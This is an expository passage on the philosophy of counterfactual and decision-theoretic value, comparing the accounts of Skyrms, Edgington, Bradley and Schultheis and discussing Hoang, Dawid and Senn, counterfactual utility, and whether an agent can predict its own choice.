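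Let Vc(A) be the conditional expected value that A had at t0 according to the chances c, which is Σ c(S | A) × u(A, S). The expected-value version of Skyrms's thesis is then

U(A) = Σ P(c) × Vc(A).

The counterfactual value of a rejected act is still an earlier conditional value, but it uses objective probabilities, and the person may revise her estimate of them.

This corrects the error about Jim at t1. The chance that the futures would do well depended on the market, so Jim's investing does not raise it. The onlooker's expected chance is 0.2, which gives −60.

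It is hard to say which past moment should supply the chances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if time is infinitely divisible, there may be no last moment before it becomes certain that A will not happen. Fernandes, in *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, suggests going back to a time when the probabilities of A and not-A were as close as possible to 0.5. In one of Fernandes's examples, Hamish could drink some wine, and this time is plausibly when he is deciding whether to drink it. So for most choices, we can use the chances at the moment of decision.

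A more serious problem appears at t2. Following Bradley, suppose the onlooker thinks the chance that Jim would make a packet if he invested is 0, 0.5 or 1. Her credences in these at t1 are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so her expected chance is 0.2. She then learns that the futures did well. This rules out a chance of 0 and leaves her with equal credences in the other two, since 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 × 1. Her expected chance is now 0.75, which gives investing a value of 50.

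But she knows that the futures did well, so she should be certain that Jim would have made a lot of money, and the value should be 100. If the futures did badly, the thesis gives −87.5 where it should give −100. A good result is compatible with a chance of one half, so she cannot infer from the result that the chance was 1 all along.

### Morgenbesser's coin

The philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser described the simplest case of this kind. You decline to bet that a fair coin will land heads. The coin is indeterministic, meaning nothing settles in advance how it will land. Someone tosses it anyway, it lands heads, and a friend says, "If you had bet, you would have won." Betting would not have affected the toss, so the friend's claim seems true.

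Suppose the bet cost 40 and paid 100 on heads, like the bookmaker's. With a fair coin, its expected value before the toss was 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 40 = 10. After the coin lands heads, it seems that the bet would have been worth 60. But Skyrms's thesis still gives 10, because one head is no evidence that a coin you know to be fair is biased, so the past chance of heads is still one half.

In Bradley's variation, you bet and won, but the friend thinks you didn't bet. When she says that you would have won if you had bet, you can reply, "Yes, that's true. In fact, I did." According to Skyrms's thesis, her remark is as likely to be false as true.

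One response is that our intuition about the coin is mistaken. When Michael Slote published the case in 1978, he suggested that the right answer to the friend might be that the coin could have come up differently if you had bet. Phillips (2007), in *Morgenbesser cases and closet determinism*, develops this suggestion and proposes that we make the mistake because we are used to processes that are deterministic for practical purposes, and we keep thinking of a process as deterministic even when a story says it isn't.

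Phillips compares two games of poker. In both, Doyle receives the three and five of clubs and folds. The next three cards are the ace, two and four of clubs, which would have given him an unbeatable hand. In the first game, the cards come from the top of a shuffled deck, so their order was already fixed when he folded, and Doyle is right to think that he would have won. In the second, an indeterministic machine generates the cards after he folds. Phillips thinks that Doyle would be wrong to think the same in this game, because different cards might have come up even if everything causally relevant to them, and therefore their probabilities, had been the same.

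Edgington replies that this makes magical thinking correct. Suppose someone wins an indeterministic lottery with 10,000 tickets and says she is glad she rubbed her rabbit's foot, because otherwise she would have lost. If Phillips is right, not rubbing it would have given her a 99.99% chance of losing, as if there had been a new draw, so her remark is almost certainly true. Phillips accepts a similar consequence about someone who wishes he had scratched his nose because his rival would then probably have lost the lottery, and regards this thought as correct but useless.

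A supporter of Skyrms can partly defend the thesis. If the prize is $10,000, the thesis assigns a value of $1 both to rubbing the foot and to not rubbing it, so it gives no one a reason to rub a rabbit's foot. The magical thought arises when the winner compares the $10,000 she received with the $1 that the alternative was worth on average. But people often want to compare what they got with what they would have got, and the thesis gives the wrong figure for that comparison.

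Ahmed, in *Out of the Closet*, argues that the intuition about Doyle does not depend on determinism. Folding makes a difference only to events it is causally relevant to, and it is not causally relevant to which cards the machine produces. So the machine would have produced the same cards if Doyle had not folded. Someone can accept each step and still believe that the machine is indeterministic. Phillips would have to deny that an event stays the same whenever nothing makes a difference to it, and that principle is harder to dismiss as a leftover from determinism.

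Ahmed also shows that using past chances conflicts with a basic form of inference. If the grass would have been wet had it rained, and the grass is dry, then it didn't rain. Suppose a geologist knows that an earthquake occurred, although its chance beforehand was 1%, and wonders whether a volcano erupted shortly before it. An eruption would have had no effect on the earthquake. On the past-chance view, she should be 99% confident that if the volcano had erupted, the earthquake would not have occurred. Since it did occur, she should be at least 99% confident that the volcano did *not* erupt. By the same reasoning, she should be 99% confident that without an eruption there would have been no earthquake, and so at least 99% confident that the volcano *did* erupt. Her credences in these two conclusions would add up to at least 1.98, when they should add up to 1.

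Someone could avoid this contradiction by applying Skyrms's thesis only to acts known not to have happened, such as a bet the agent remembers declining. The geologist would then need another theory for an eruption that may have happened, even though she would use the same words about it.

### Updating the past chances

Edgington keeps the past chances but updates them on some of what happened later. Suppose her car breaks down on the way to the airport and she misses her flight. She tells the mechanic that if she had caught it, she would be halfway to Paris. The mechanic has heard on the radio that the plane crashed, and tells her she would be dead. Her absence had nothing to do with the crash. The mechanic seems to be right, even though the crash was a rare chance event.

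Let F be the facts about the period between A and S that are causally independent of A and affect the chance of S. Edgington's formula, as Bradley presents it, is

P(A □→ S) = Σ P(c) × c(S | A and F),

and the corresponding expected value is

U(A) = Σ P(c) × [Σ c(S | A and F) × u(A, S)].

For the declined bet, F includes the coin landing heads, so the value is 60. For the bus, F includes the punctual buses, so the value is 98. The lottery draw was independent of the rabbit's foot, so the winner would have won without rubbing it.

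Edgington thinks we use hindsight in this way because it helps us work out what happened. A friend who has heard about the crash and then sees her alive can reason that she must have missed the plane, since if she had caught it she would be dead. A calculation that left out the crash would not support this conclusion.

Her formula still uses a conditional probability, but no one could reasonably have had it as a credence at t0, because nobody had good reason to expect a crash. Edgington is willing to say that a doomsayer who predicted that she would die if she caught the plane turned out to be right. Phillips reports an objection by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who asked what could make that prediction right, given that the chance of a crash really was tiny. Bennett thought we call the prediction right only because we already accept the later counterfactual. If so, we cannot explain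 the counterfactual as an earlier conditional that has moved into the past.

The restriction to causally independent facts also creates a problem. Hájek (2014), in *Probabilities of counterfactuals and counterfactual probabilities*, supposes that the plane crashed because it was carrying too many people. With Edgington on board it would have been even heavier, so it would surely have crashed. But in this case the crash is not causally independent of whether she boards, so her rule does not let us take it into account. The same problem could arise in the traveller's case if her bus was late because it was overcrowded.

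Bradley has a related objection. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and it lands heads. It seems right to say that if the coin had been tossed, it would have landed heads, because it was tossed and did land heads. But landing heads depends causally on the toss, so Edgington's rule leaves the probability of this conditional at one half. This affects the value of acts that people actually perform. If the bookmaker tosses a fair coin only when the agent bets, and she bets and wins, the rule gives her bet a value of 10, although she has just gained 60 from it.

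Dropping the restriction would not work either. Suppose Jim invested in housing instead of ostrich futures and made a lot of money, while ostrich futures did badly. Without the restriction, F would include the fact that he made a lot of money. We would have to conclude that he would have made a lot of money by investing in ostrich futures, which is absurd.

### Asking a fully informed expert

Bradley's own proposal uses an imaginary expert who reasons perfectly and always knows as much about the world as anyone could know at that time. She knows most facts about the past and present, but not the results of chance events that have not happened yet. We don't know exactly what she thinks, so we should adopt the credence that we expect her to have:

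P(A □→ S) = Σ P(e) × e(S | A).

Each e is a hypothesis about the expert's *present* credences, and P(e) is our credence in that hypothesis. If Ve(A) is the conditional expected value of A according to e, then

U(A) = Σ P(e) × Ve(A).

This formula makes a counterfactual value from conditional ones, without treating acts as misleading evidence. The onlooker learns something about the market if Jim invests, but the expert already knows the state of the market, so his choice tells her nothing about it. Her credence that he would make a packet if he invested is therefore the same whether or not he invests. Bradley writes this as

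P(A □→ S) = P(A □→ S | A) = P(S | A),

where P is now the expert's credence. The first equality holds because A gives her no evidence, and the second is the collapse lemma again. For the expert, V and U are equal. In Newcomb's problem she would know what was in the opaque box, so she would agree with the two-boxer that one-boxing would have paid nothing if the box was empty.

The expert's credences also change with events. Before Morgenbesser's coin lands, she gives heads a probability of one half, and the bet is worth 10. Afterwards she knows that it landed heads, and the bet would have been worth 60. She is also certain that if the coin had been tossed, it would have landed heads, and Edgington's rule could not explain this certainty.

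The table compares the four accounts' values after the news arrives. For Skyrms's thesis, it assumes that the traveller thought each bus had either a 0.5 or a 0.7 chance of being punctual, so her expected chance cannot rise above 0.7 however many punctual buses she hears about.

| Account | Bus, when all buses were punctual | Jim's investment, when the futures did well | Declined bet, when the coin landed heads |
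|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier conditional credence | 58 | 80 | 10 |
| Expected past chance | At most 68 | 50 | 10 |
| Past chance updated on independent facts | 98 | 100 | 60 |
| Expected credence of the expert | 98 | 100 | 60 |

Bradley's account may still rely on the causal judgement that Edgington stated openly. In the housing case, the expert knows at t2 that Jim did not invest in ostrich futures, so she cannot use the usual ratio to work out what to expect if he did. Bradley supplies her conditional credences by noting that the performance of the futures was causally independent of Jim's decision. This is sensible, but someone who did not know which facts to hold fixed could not find out by asking what the expert thinks.

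Bradley counts it in favour of his account that if A and S both happened, then S would have happened if A had. Fernandes rejects this result to avoid the odd consequence that a chancy outcome would depend on every earlier event, however unrelated. This seems a greater danger for people who combine Bradley's verdict about actual events with past chances for everything else. If a lottery winner rubbed her rabbit's foot before the draw, they would say that she would have won if she had rubbed it, and would probably have lost if she had not. Bradley's expert knows which ticket won, and would say that she would have won either way.

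### Schultheis's proof against Skyrms's thesis

Schultheis argues that Skyrms's thesis fails even if we set aside Morgenbesser's coin. She proves that anyone who follows the thesis and is unsure whether S would have held if A had been done must be certain that the past chance of S given A was 0 or 1. The proof assumes that a person's rational credences stay rational when she conditionalizes on anything she had not ruled out.

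1. If she were certain that A □→ S is true, the thesis would require her expected chance to be 1. No chance can be greater than 1, so she would have to be certain that Ch = 1.
2. If she were certain that A □→ S is false, her expected chance would have to be 0, so she would have to give no credence to Ch = 1.
3. These rules also apply to the credences she would have after learning that A □→ S is true or that it is false. So P(Ch = 1 | A □→ S) = 1, and P(Ch = 1 | not-(A □→ S)) = 0.
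4. Her overall credence that Ch = 1 is the average of these two figures, weighted by her credences in A □→ S and its negation. So P(Ch = 1) = P(A □→ S).
5. By the thesis, P(A □→ S) = Σ x × P(Ch = x). So P(Ch = 1) = Σ x × P(Ch = x).

The sum in the last line already includes 1 × P(Ch = 1), so its other terms must all be zero. She therefore cannot give any credence to a chance strictly between 0 and 1.

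The bookmaker's coin shows how serious this problem is. The agent declined the bet, and the coin stayed in the bookmaker's pocket. She is certain that its chance of landing heads was either 0.3 or 0.6, and her credence that it would have landed heads is 0.45. By step 4, her credence that its chance of heads was 1 must also be 0.45, even though she has ruled out a chance of 1.

Bradley's formula has the same form as Skyrms's, with the expert's credence in place of the past chance, so the proof seems to count against it too. If the formula holds for every rational person, including one who has conditionalized on the counterfactual, the agent must be certain that the expert has no doubt about it. But the expert does not know how an untossed coin would have landed.

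The proof requires A □→ S to be a proposition that is true or false, because we can conditionalize only on such propositions. Someone who accepts the definite-outcome reading, and with it conditional excluded middle, cannot object to this. But Skyrms and Edgington deny that counterfactuals have truth values. Skyrms presented his formula as a measure of how assertable a counterfactual is, rather than how likely it is to be true.

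Hájek doubts that such measures deserve to be called probabilities. A person's probabilities normally guide her betting. Suppose you know that nobody tossed a fair die at noon. Edgington would have you assign probability 5/6 to the claim that if it had been tossed, it would have landed on a number greater than 1. You can't bet on this claim if it is neither true nor false. You could bet that the die landed above 1 *given* that someone tossed it, but you know the bet is already off, so it is worth nothing to you.

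Hájek also thinks that if counterfactuals have no truth values, it is unclear how to combine those with different "if" clauses. This matters less for expected values, because to work out U(A) we suppose only that A is done. The chances of the possible outcomes given A add up to 1, so we can use them as weights even if they aren't the probabilities of any propositions.

### Schultheis's replacement

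Schultheis prefers to keep truth values and change the thesis. She starts from the Principal Principle, David Lewis's rule for making credences follow chances. In her version, someone who learns what the chances were at the beginning of the world should set her credence in a claim to the probability those chances give it conditional on all of her evidence.

This does not work directly for counterfactuals. Suppose you know that you did not strike a match, and consider whether it would have lit if you had. Your evidence includes the fact that you did not strike it, so the probability of its lighting given your evidence *and* your striking it is undefined. Leaving out only that fact does not help, because you also know that the match did not light. Schultheis therefore uses only the evidence that you hold fixed when you evaluate the counterfactual. If E is all of your evidence and E⁻ is the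 part you hold fixed, then

P(A □→ S | E and π) = π(S | A and E⁻),

where π, on the left, is the hypothesis that those initial chances were the true ones, and P is the credence function of a rational person who does not yet have any evidence.

The evidence we hold fixed depends partly on the "if" clause. Suppose John has eaten breakfast every day this year. If he had forgotten it on Tuesday, that would have been the first time. In judging this, we hold fixed that he ate it on Monday. When we ask about Wednesday instead, we also hold fixed that he ate it on Tuesday. The evidence held fixed also depends on the context in which someone speaks, so Schultheis's final principle requires the counterfactual and that evidence to belong to the same context.

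This requirement blocks the proof at step 3. Skyrms's thesis connects one counterfactual with one claim about chance, whatever the person learns. On Schultheis's theory, new information can change what a person holds fixed, and therefore which proposition the counterfactual expresses. So we can't use a rule for someone who is certain of the counterfactual in her own context to work out what another person should think after conditionalizing on that same proposition in a different context.

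To get an expected value, we average over the hypotheses about the initial chances, using the person's credences given all her evidence:

U(A) = Σ P(π | E) × [Σ π(S | A and E⁻) × u(A, S)].

At t2 the traveller holds fixed that every bus was punctual, but not that she took the train, so the bus would have been worth 98. Schultheis does not offer a new theory of what people hold fixed. She suggests Edgington's for readers who want one, on which people hold fixed the history before A and later facts that are causally independent of A. Anyone who adopts that theory also faces the problem of the overloaded plane.

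Schultheis uses the same theory for indicatives. She thinks "if" has the same meaning in both kinds of conditional, and that they differ only in what a person holds fixed. A person considering an indicative holds fixed everything they know, but for a counterfactual they hold fixed only part of it. A single theory of conditionals is therefore compatible with the onlooker giving Jim's investment two different values at the same moment.

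However, the theory implies that "If I had taken the bus, I would have been on time" can express one proposition at t1 and another at t2, so the traveller may not be changing her mind about a single proposition when she raises the value of the bus from 58 to 98. This seems to conflict with how people talk when they get new information. In an example of Edgington's, someone warns you that you will get a shock if you touch a wire. You don't touch it, and a test then shows that the power is off. The person who warned you would naturally say "I was wrong", as if the warning and the later counterfactual were about the same thing.

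## Which value should be used to judge a past decision and learn from it?

Suppose the traveller arrives on time by train and later learns that the bus would have left her 8 better off. Her choice did not turn out best, but it was still reasonable, because the train had the higher expected value given what she believed at the time.

The philosopher Andrew Bacon separates an option's expected value from its actual value, which is roughly how good the results would in fact be if you took it. In his example, a bet wins $5 if a fair coin lands heads and loses $1 if it lands tails. The bet's expected value is $2, but if the coin is going to land tails, its actual value is −$1. Someone who accepts it and loses a dollar has made a reasonable choice with a bad result. If she accepted 100 such bets, she could expect to win about $200.

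We can therefore use past expected values to judge whether a choice was reasonable, and the updated counterfactual value to judge whether another choice would have turned out better. However, an option can have two past expected values. For the traveller with a knack for picking the bus on clear mornings, V was higher for the bus and U was higher for the train, so a supporter of EDT would criticize her for taking the train, and a supporter of CDT would criticize her for taking the bus.

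Bacon shows that a counterfactual decision theory of Stalnaker's can be restated as the rule of maximizing expected actual value. He also argues that no quantity plays the role of actual value in Jeffrey's theory, which uses V. In Newcomb's problem, for instance, EDT recommends one-boxing to an agent who is certain that two-boxing has the higher actual value. For CDT, a reasonable choice is the agent's best estimate of what will turn out best, but a defender of EDT has to explain reasonableness in some other way.

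### Hoang's Bayesian counterfactuals

Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, proposes a way to judge decisions that uses nothing beyond the laws of probability. Hoang divides an agent into an epistemic system, Emma, which forms beliefs, and a decision system, Dan, which chooses. Emma "counterfactually prefers" a decision X if, for every alternative Y,

E[R | X] ≥ E[R | Y],

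where E[R | X] is the reward she expects given that Dan chooses X. This is the conditional expected value V under another name.

Hoang's example is the argument over COVID-19 lockdowns. Some observers accepted that the economy suffered during lockdown but argued that it would have suffered a similar blow without one. Once they also counted public health, they concluded that lockdown was the better decision. Hoang writes their claim as

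E[Welfare | Lockdown] ≥ E[Welfare | No lockdown].

Some opponents accepted this way of settling the question but disagreed about the estimates. Hoang adds that both expectations should also be conditional on all the data available at the time of the decision, including how dangerously the disease was spreading.

The method avoids blaming a decision-maker for what nobody could have known. But the observers made a claim about what would have happened without a lockdown, and a conditional expectation may not measure that. Suppose an outbreak is equally likely to be severe or mild, and the government will lock down with probability 0.9 if it is severe and 0.1 if it is mild. The table gives welfare in each case.

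| | Severe outbreak | Mild outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Lockdown | −60 | −30 |
| No lockdown | −100 | −10 |

For someone who does not know how severe the outbreak is, expected welfare is 0.9 × (−60) + 0.1 × (−30) = −57 given a lockdown and 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × (−10) = −19 given no lockdown. Lockdown looks much worse because it is a sign of a severe outbreak. Under interventional supposition, expected welfare is −45 with a lockdown and −55 without one, so lockdown looks better.

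If the data show how severe the outbreak is, Hoang's requirement about data removes the problem, and the comparison in a severe outbreak is between −60 and −100. But Dan may respond to signs that have not reached Emma. His choice is then still evidence to her, and V and U can still differ. When they do, Hoang's definition uses V, on the grounds that the do-operator, the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for interventions, is not purely Bayesian because it requires a causal model as well as the laws of probability. That is true, but it does not show that V describes what would have happened to the economy.

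The definition also requires Emma to give every option a probability above zero. Once she knows what Dan chose, the other options have probability zero, so she has to use the expectations she had beforehand. With those she can judge whether the choice was reasonable, but not whether another would have turned out better.

Hoang also proves that no agent can guarantee a decision it counterfactually prefers. Dan must pick one of n closed boxes. A predictor who knows Emma's credences about Dan's choice puts the reward in the first box to which she gives a credence of 1/n or less. At least one box qualifies because her credences add up to 1. Emma can work out which box holds the reward, so she regards every other choice as bad, but she thinks the probability that Dan will pick that box is at most 1/n. With ten boxes, she is at least 90% confident that he will choose badly. Hoang concludes that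 counterfactual optimality is a property that decisions may or may not have, rather than a procedure for making them.

### Does learning require counterfactuals?

The traveller's news about the bus also affects her estimate for tomorrow's journey. Suppose she thought the bus had either a 0.5 or a 0.7 chance of being on time each day, and considered the two equally likely. She then learns only that the one bus she could have caught was on time, so that journey would have been worth 98. Her probability that the chance is 0.7 rises only to 0.35 / 0.6, or about 0.58. Tomorrow's bus therefore has a probability of about 0.62 of being on time and an expected value of about 60, while the train is still worth 80. If she used 98 as her estimate for tomorrow's bus, she would switch to it by mistake.

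Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, argue that decision-makers never need more than predictions of what will happen under each option. In their main example, patients recover with probability 0.49 if doctors treat them and 0.21 if not. Doctors who know nothing else relevant should treat them all, and 49% will recover. When a treated patient recovers, we may wonder whether he would have recovered anyway. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment, so we could not learn from even a very large trial how many patients the treatment helped. In this example, it could have helped from 28% to 49% of them and harmed from none to 21%.

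Pearl and Scott Mueller want doctors to take these probabilities of benefit and harm into account. Dawid and Senn reply with the example of a group of men for whom additional data establish that the treatment would help 49% and harm 21%. A doctor who gave harm three times the weight of benefit would withhold the treatment, since 3 × 0.21 is more than 0.49. Only 21% of the men would then recover, and Dawid and Senn find it difficult to see how that could be ethical.

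They reject any appeal to how a particular patient would have fared under the treatment he did not get. But they accept some of what decision theorists call counterfactual, since their recovery rates describe what happens when a doctor imposes a treatment. These rates are interventional, like the weights in U.

In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) argue that counterfactuals can help an agent that learns by trial and error. They propose that the agent consider which action it was initially inclined to choose, because whatever caused that inclination may also affect the outcome.

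Dawid and Senn's own figures for the men show how much this can matter. When the men are free to choose, 70% take the treatment and 30% decline it, and 70% of each group recover. A trial that ignores their wishes finds only that 49% recover with treatment and 21% without. Combining the two sources gives the recovery rate without treatment among men who want it:

(0.21 − 0.21) / 0.7 = 0.

The first 0.21 is the recovery rate when nobody gets the treatment. The second is the share of all men who both decline treatment and recover, and 0.7 is the share who want treatment. The same reasoning gives (0.49 − 0.49) / 0.3 = 0 for men who do not want the treatment but get it. Treating everyone cures 49%, whereas letting each man choose cures 70%.

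The first calculation shows what would have happened to the men who took the treatment if they hadn't. It also predicts what will happen to the next man who wants the treatment and doesn't get it. Dawid and Senn accept that doctors should use a patient's intention if they know it, but regard it as one more fact about him before treatment, like his age. They also doubt that men in a trial would be similar enough to men in ordinary practice for the calculation to work. In *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, Park and Lee (2026) study learners that can use counterfactual actions. They also warn that a counterfactual may be well defined mathematically but impossible to test. In this case, a doctor would need to discover each man's intention before overriding it.

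Good interventional predictions therefore seem to be enough for choosing well in similar future cases, as long as they account for the agent's inclinations. Counterfactuals about past cases can be one way to reach those predictions. Counterfactuals are harder to avoid when someone wants to know whether a particular act made a difference, as in Bareinboim and colleagues' example of asking whether braking hard prevented an accident.

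### What people infer about the options they rejected

People often revise their opinion of an option they rejected without learning anything new about it. Biderman and Shohamy (2021), in *Memory and decision making interact to shape the value of unchosen options*, studied this with 612 participants across five data sets. They preregistered the largest experiment, which had 235 participants.

Participants played art dealers. They chose the painting in each pair that they thought would earn more at auction and wrote down their reasons. Later they learned whether each chosen painting had made a profit, but heard nothing about the rejected ones. They then chose again, either between two paintings they had chosen before or between two they had rejected. Finally, they took a surprise test of which paintings had originally appeared together.

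In the preregistered experiment, participants choosing between two previously chosen paintings picked the profitable one 92% of the time. Between two rejected paintings, they picked the one they had rejected for a profitable painting only 43% of the time, so they tended to prefer a rejected painting if the one they had chosen over it had not made a profit. They also guessed that 54% of the paintings they had rejected for an unprofitable one had made a profit, but only 39% of those they had rejected for a profitable one.

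Participants who remembered the pairs better showed a stronger inverse effect. Within individuals, memory was also better for pairs whose two paintings they gave opposite results (75% remembered correctly) than for pairs whose paintings they gave the same result (68%). The other four data sets showed both the inverse effect and its correlation with memory. But when Biderman and Shohamy showed some pairs more often, participants remembered those pairs better without showing a stronger effect, so it is unclear whether better memory causes the effect.

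Only 22 of the 235 participants said they had assumed that if one painting in a pair failed, the other probably succeeded. Without those 22, the effect was still present, at 45%. Biderman and Shohamy leave open whether participants were thinking about what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

A newer study by Akram Bakkour, Xinyue Li and Zimeng Wang suggests that these inferences can extend to new, similar options. Steimer (2026) reports in *Exploring how counterfactual thinking and memory influences decisions* that participants chose between images for stamps and learned only what the chosen stamps were worth. If someone chose an apple over carrots and the apple stamp proved worthless, they became more likely to choose new images of vegetables.

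These results don't show that people ought to think this way. Whether the inference is sound depends on how the outcomes are related. If exactly one painting in each pair makes a profit, the chosen painting's failure proves that the other succeeded. If the results are independent, the failure is no evidence about the other painting. If the paintings are alike and buyers have lost interest in that style, the failure is evidence that the other would have failed too. Biderman and Shohamy's instructions did not mention any dependence between the two paintings' results.

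### When an outcome's value depends on the alternative

So far, the value of arriving late by train has been the same whether or not the bus was on time. But the traveller might mind her late arrival more if the bus was on time. News about the bus would then change the value of her actual journey as well as the value of taking the bus.

Bradley and Stefánsson's *Counterfactual Desirability* extends Jeffrey's decision theory to preferences of this kind. One application is the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices between gambles that standard expected utility theory cannot explain. Winning nothing may be worse for someone who could have had a large sum for certain.

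Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, give such preferences a general form. A standard utility depends on the decision d and its outcome. With two options, a counterfactual utility

ũ(d; y₀, y₁)

depends on the decision and on the outcomes of both options, y₀ and y₁, only one of which actually happens.

In one of their examples, a judge must either release an arrestee or impose cash bail. The arrestee has a 1/6 chance of being rearrested before trial if released and a 1/7 chance if given bail. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest that would have happened under release in 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42 of cases, and release prevents one that would have happened under bail in 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42. Suppose the judge assigns a value of 1 to a release that prevents a rearrest, 0.5 to bail that prevents one, and 0 to everything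 else. The expected value is then 5/42 for release and 0.5 × 6/42 = 3/42 for bail, so the judge should release the arrestee even though bail leads to fewer rearrests.

Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil had used the same numbers for a game of Russian roulette, in which the gun more likely to kill you comes out as the better choice. They took this as a sign that counterfactual utilities violate John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's standard axioms of rational preference. The axioms require that an agent can compare any two prospects and that her preferences do not run in a circle. If she prefers one prospect to another, she must still prefer it after mixing each with the same third prospect in the same proportions. Small enough changes in probability must not reverse a strict preference.

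Koch and colleagues' main result is that if a prospect specifies what an agent does and what every option would produce, her preferences over prospects satisfy all four axioms exactly when she ranks them by the expected value of some counterfactual utility. Violations can appear when a prospect specifies only the outcomes she actually gets. For example, suppose lottery *a* pays 2, 4 or 9, lottery *b* pays 1, 6 or 8, and lottery *c* pays 3, 5 or 7, with equal probabilities and independent draws. An agent who wants only to do better than the lottery she rejected will choose *a* over *b*, *b* over *c*, and *c* over *a*, because each choice beats the rejected lottery with probability 5/9. But Koch and colleagues treat *a* with *b* as the alternative as a different prospect from *a* with *c* as the alternative, so her preferences over the full prospects do not form a cycle.

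The theorem shows that such preferences can be coherent, not that anyone should have them. Koch and colleagues think decision-makers, not statisticians, should choose the utility function. An agent who adds an axiom requiring indifference to what the other options would have produced has a standard utility again.

Dawid and Senn's objection about unobservable facts also still applies. The judge's recommendation to release assumed that the two outcomes are independent. If bail instead never causes a rearrest, it prevents a rearrest in 6/7 − 5/6 = 1/42 of cases. Release is then worth 0 and bail 1/84, so the judge should impose bail. Rearrest rates would be the same under either assumption, and no one can both release an arrestee and impose bail on him to see which is true.

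## What if the agent already knows what it will do?

Suppose the traveller takes the train every morning and is certain, before she chooses, that she will take it today. Her credence in taking the bus is then zero, so the ratio formula requires dividing by zero, and the bus has no conditional expected value. V(train) is still 80, but under EDT she should choose the action with the highest V, and she has nothing to compare the 80 with. A missing value after a choice only makes it harder to judge the option she turned down, but a missing value before a choice leaves EDT without a recommendation. The counterfactual expected value of the bus is still 58.

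*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) shows that this problem extends beyond people with fixed habits. If an agent and its surroundings are both deterministic, a sufficiently accurate description of them gives probability zero to every action the agent will not take, so EDT can evaluate fewer options as the agent learns more about itself.

### Actions that almost never happen

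Giving an action a very small probability avoids the division by zero but can produce a strange value. Suppose a robot can take a left-hand path worth 0 or a right-hand path worth −10, and being hit by a cosmic ray reduces the value by a further 1,000. The robot prefers the left and would go right only if a ray had scrambled its circuits. If it supposes interventionally that it goes right, a ray remains extremely unlikely, so U(right) is about −10. If it supposes evidentially that it goes right, it must conclude that a ray has hit it, so V(right) is −10 − 1,000 = −1,010.

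The ray does not have to be the only possible cause of the robot going right. Suppose the probability that a ray sends the robot right is one in a million, and the probability that it goes right for some harmless reason is one in a billion. Given that it goes right, the probability of a ray is about 0.999, and V(right) is about −1,009. V(right) depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, even though both are negligible.

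EDT and CDT both recommend the left-hand path here. But if the right-hand path were worth +10, CDT would recommend it, while a robot that followed EDT and habitually went left would calculate a V(right) of about −989 and keep going left. Because the robot would rarely go right on purpose, going right would be a sign of a malfunction. Soares and Fallenstein describe a similar agent, which almost always takes the worse action and would pay a large sum to be reset if it learned that it was taking the better one. They conclude that the main problem is that V can reflect correlations between an action and whatever might cause it, rather than that V is sometimes undefined.

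### Doing without the ratio, or without certainty

Alfréd Rényi, a mathematician, and Karl Popper, a philosopher, each treated conditional probability as basic instead of defining it by a ratio. The ratio formula then becomes a rule that conditional probabilities must obey:

P(S and A) = P(S | A) × P(A).

If P(A) is zero, both sides are zero whatever P(S | A) is. The traveller can therefore be certain that she will not take the bus and still give the bus a 0.6 probability of being on time if she takes it. Liu and Price (2019) note in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* that the philosopher Frank Ramsey had already held that a person can have a degree of belief in q given p without a definite degree of belief in p.

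This approach allows the traveller to assign a value to the bus but does not determine what that value should be. Any probability from 0 to 1 would satisfy the rule as well as 0.6 does, so the bus could be worth anything from −2 to 98. She needs some other basis for her figure, such as the bus company's record. The robot could also keep treating a turn to the right as proof of a cosmic ray, which would again make V(right) −1,010.

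Another response is forced exploration, in which the agent occasionally chooses at random so that no action has probability zero. If the robot goes right at random once in a thousand decisions, a ray is no longer the most likely explanation for going right, and V(right) rises to about −11. The random choices reduce the value it gets by only 0.01 per decision on average, but an agent that explored this way would eventually press Demski's world-destroying button. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory to add uncertainty just so that the formula works. An action may also have different results when taken at random than when taken on purpose, especially if someone else can tell the difference.

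### Can you predict a choice while making it?

Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi deny that a deliberating agent should have credences about her own choice. Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz distinguishes a weak thesis, that the agent gives none of her options a probability of 0 or 1, from a strong thesis, that she gives them no probabilities at all. The weak thesis rules out the traveller's certainty that she will take the train, and the strong thesis also rules out her original credence of 0.5 in each option.

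One of Spohn's arguments starts from the fact that we can usually infer how confident someone is in a claim from the odds at which she would bet on it. Suppose someone offers the traveller a bet that she will take the bus. The bus is worth 22 less to her than the train, so she should accept if winning would leave her more than 22 better off. She should accept a bet that costs 60 and pays 90, and then take the bus, because 58 + 30 = 88 is more than the 80 she would get from the train. She should decline a bet that costs 30 and pays 45, because 58 + 15 = 73 is less than 80. The odds are the same in both cases, so we can't infer a credence from her decisions.

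Rabinowicz points out that this assumes she is certain that she would take the bus after accepting the first bet, which is the sort of self-prediction the thesis rules out. He repairs the argument by observing that merely offering her the bet could make her more likely to take the bus. But he thinks this shows only that betting odds are sometimes a poor measure of credence. Hájek gives a similar example in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if a million dollars depended on it.

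Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, gives another argument. If the traveller can bet on her own choice, she can take the train and bet that she will take it. She cannot lose this bet if she carries out her plan, so she should be willing to pay up to 100 for a bet that pays 100. If her odds measure her credence, she is certain that she will take the train. Levi also holds that an action is not an option for her if she is certain that she will not perform it. The bus is therefore not an option, and the principle that she should choose the best option rules nothing out. Levi avoids this result by denying that she has a credence about her choice.

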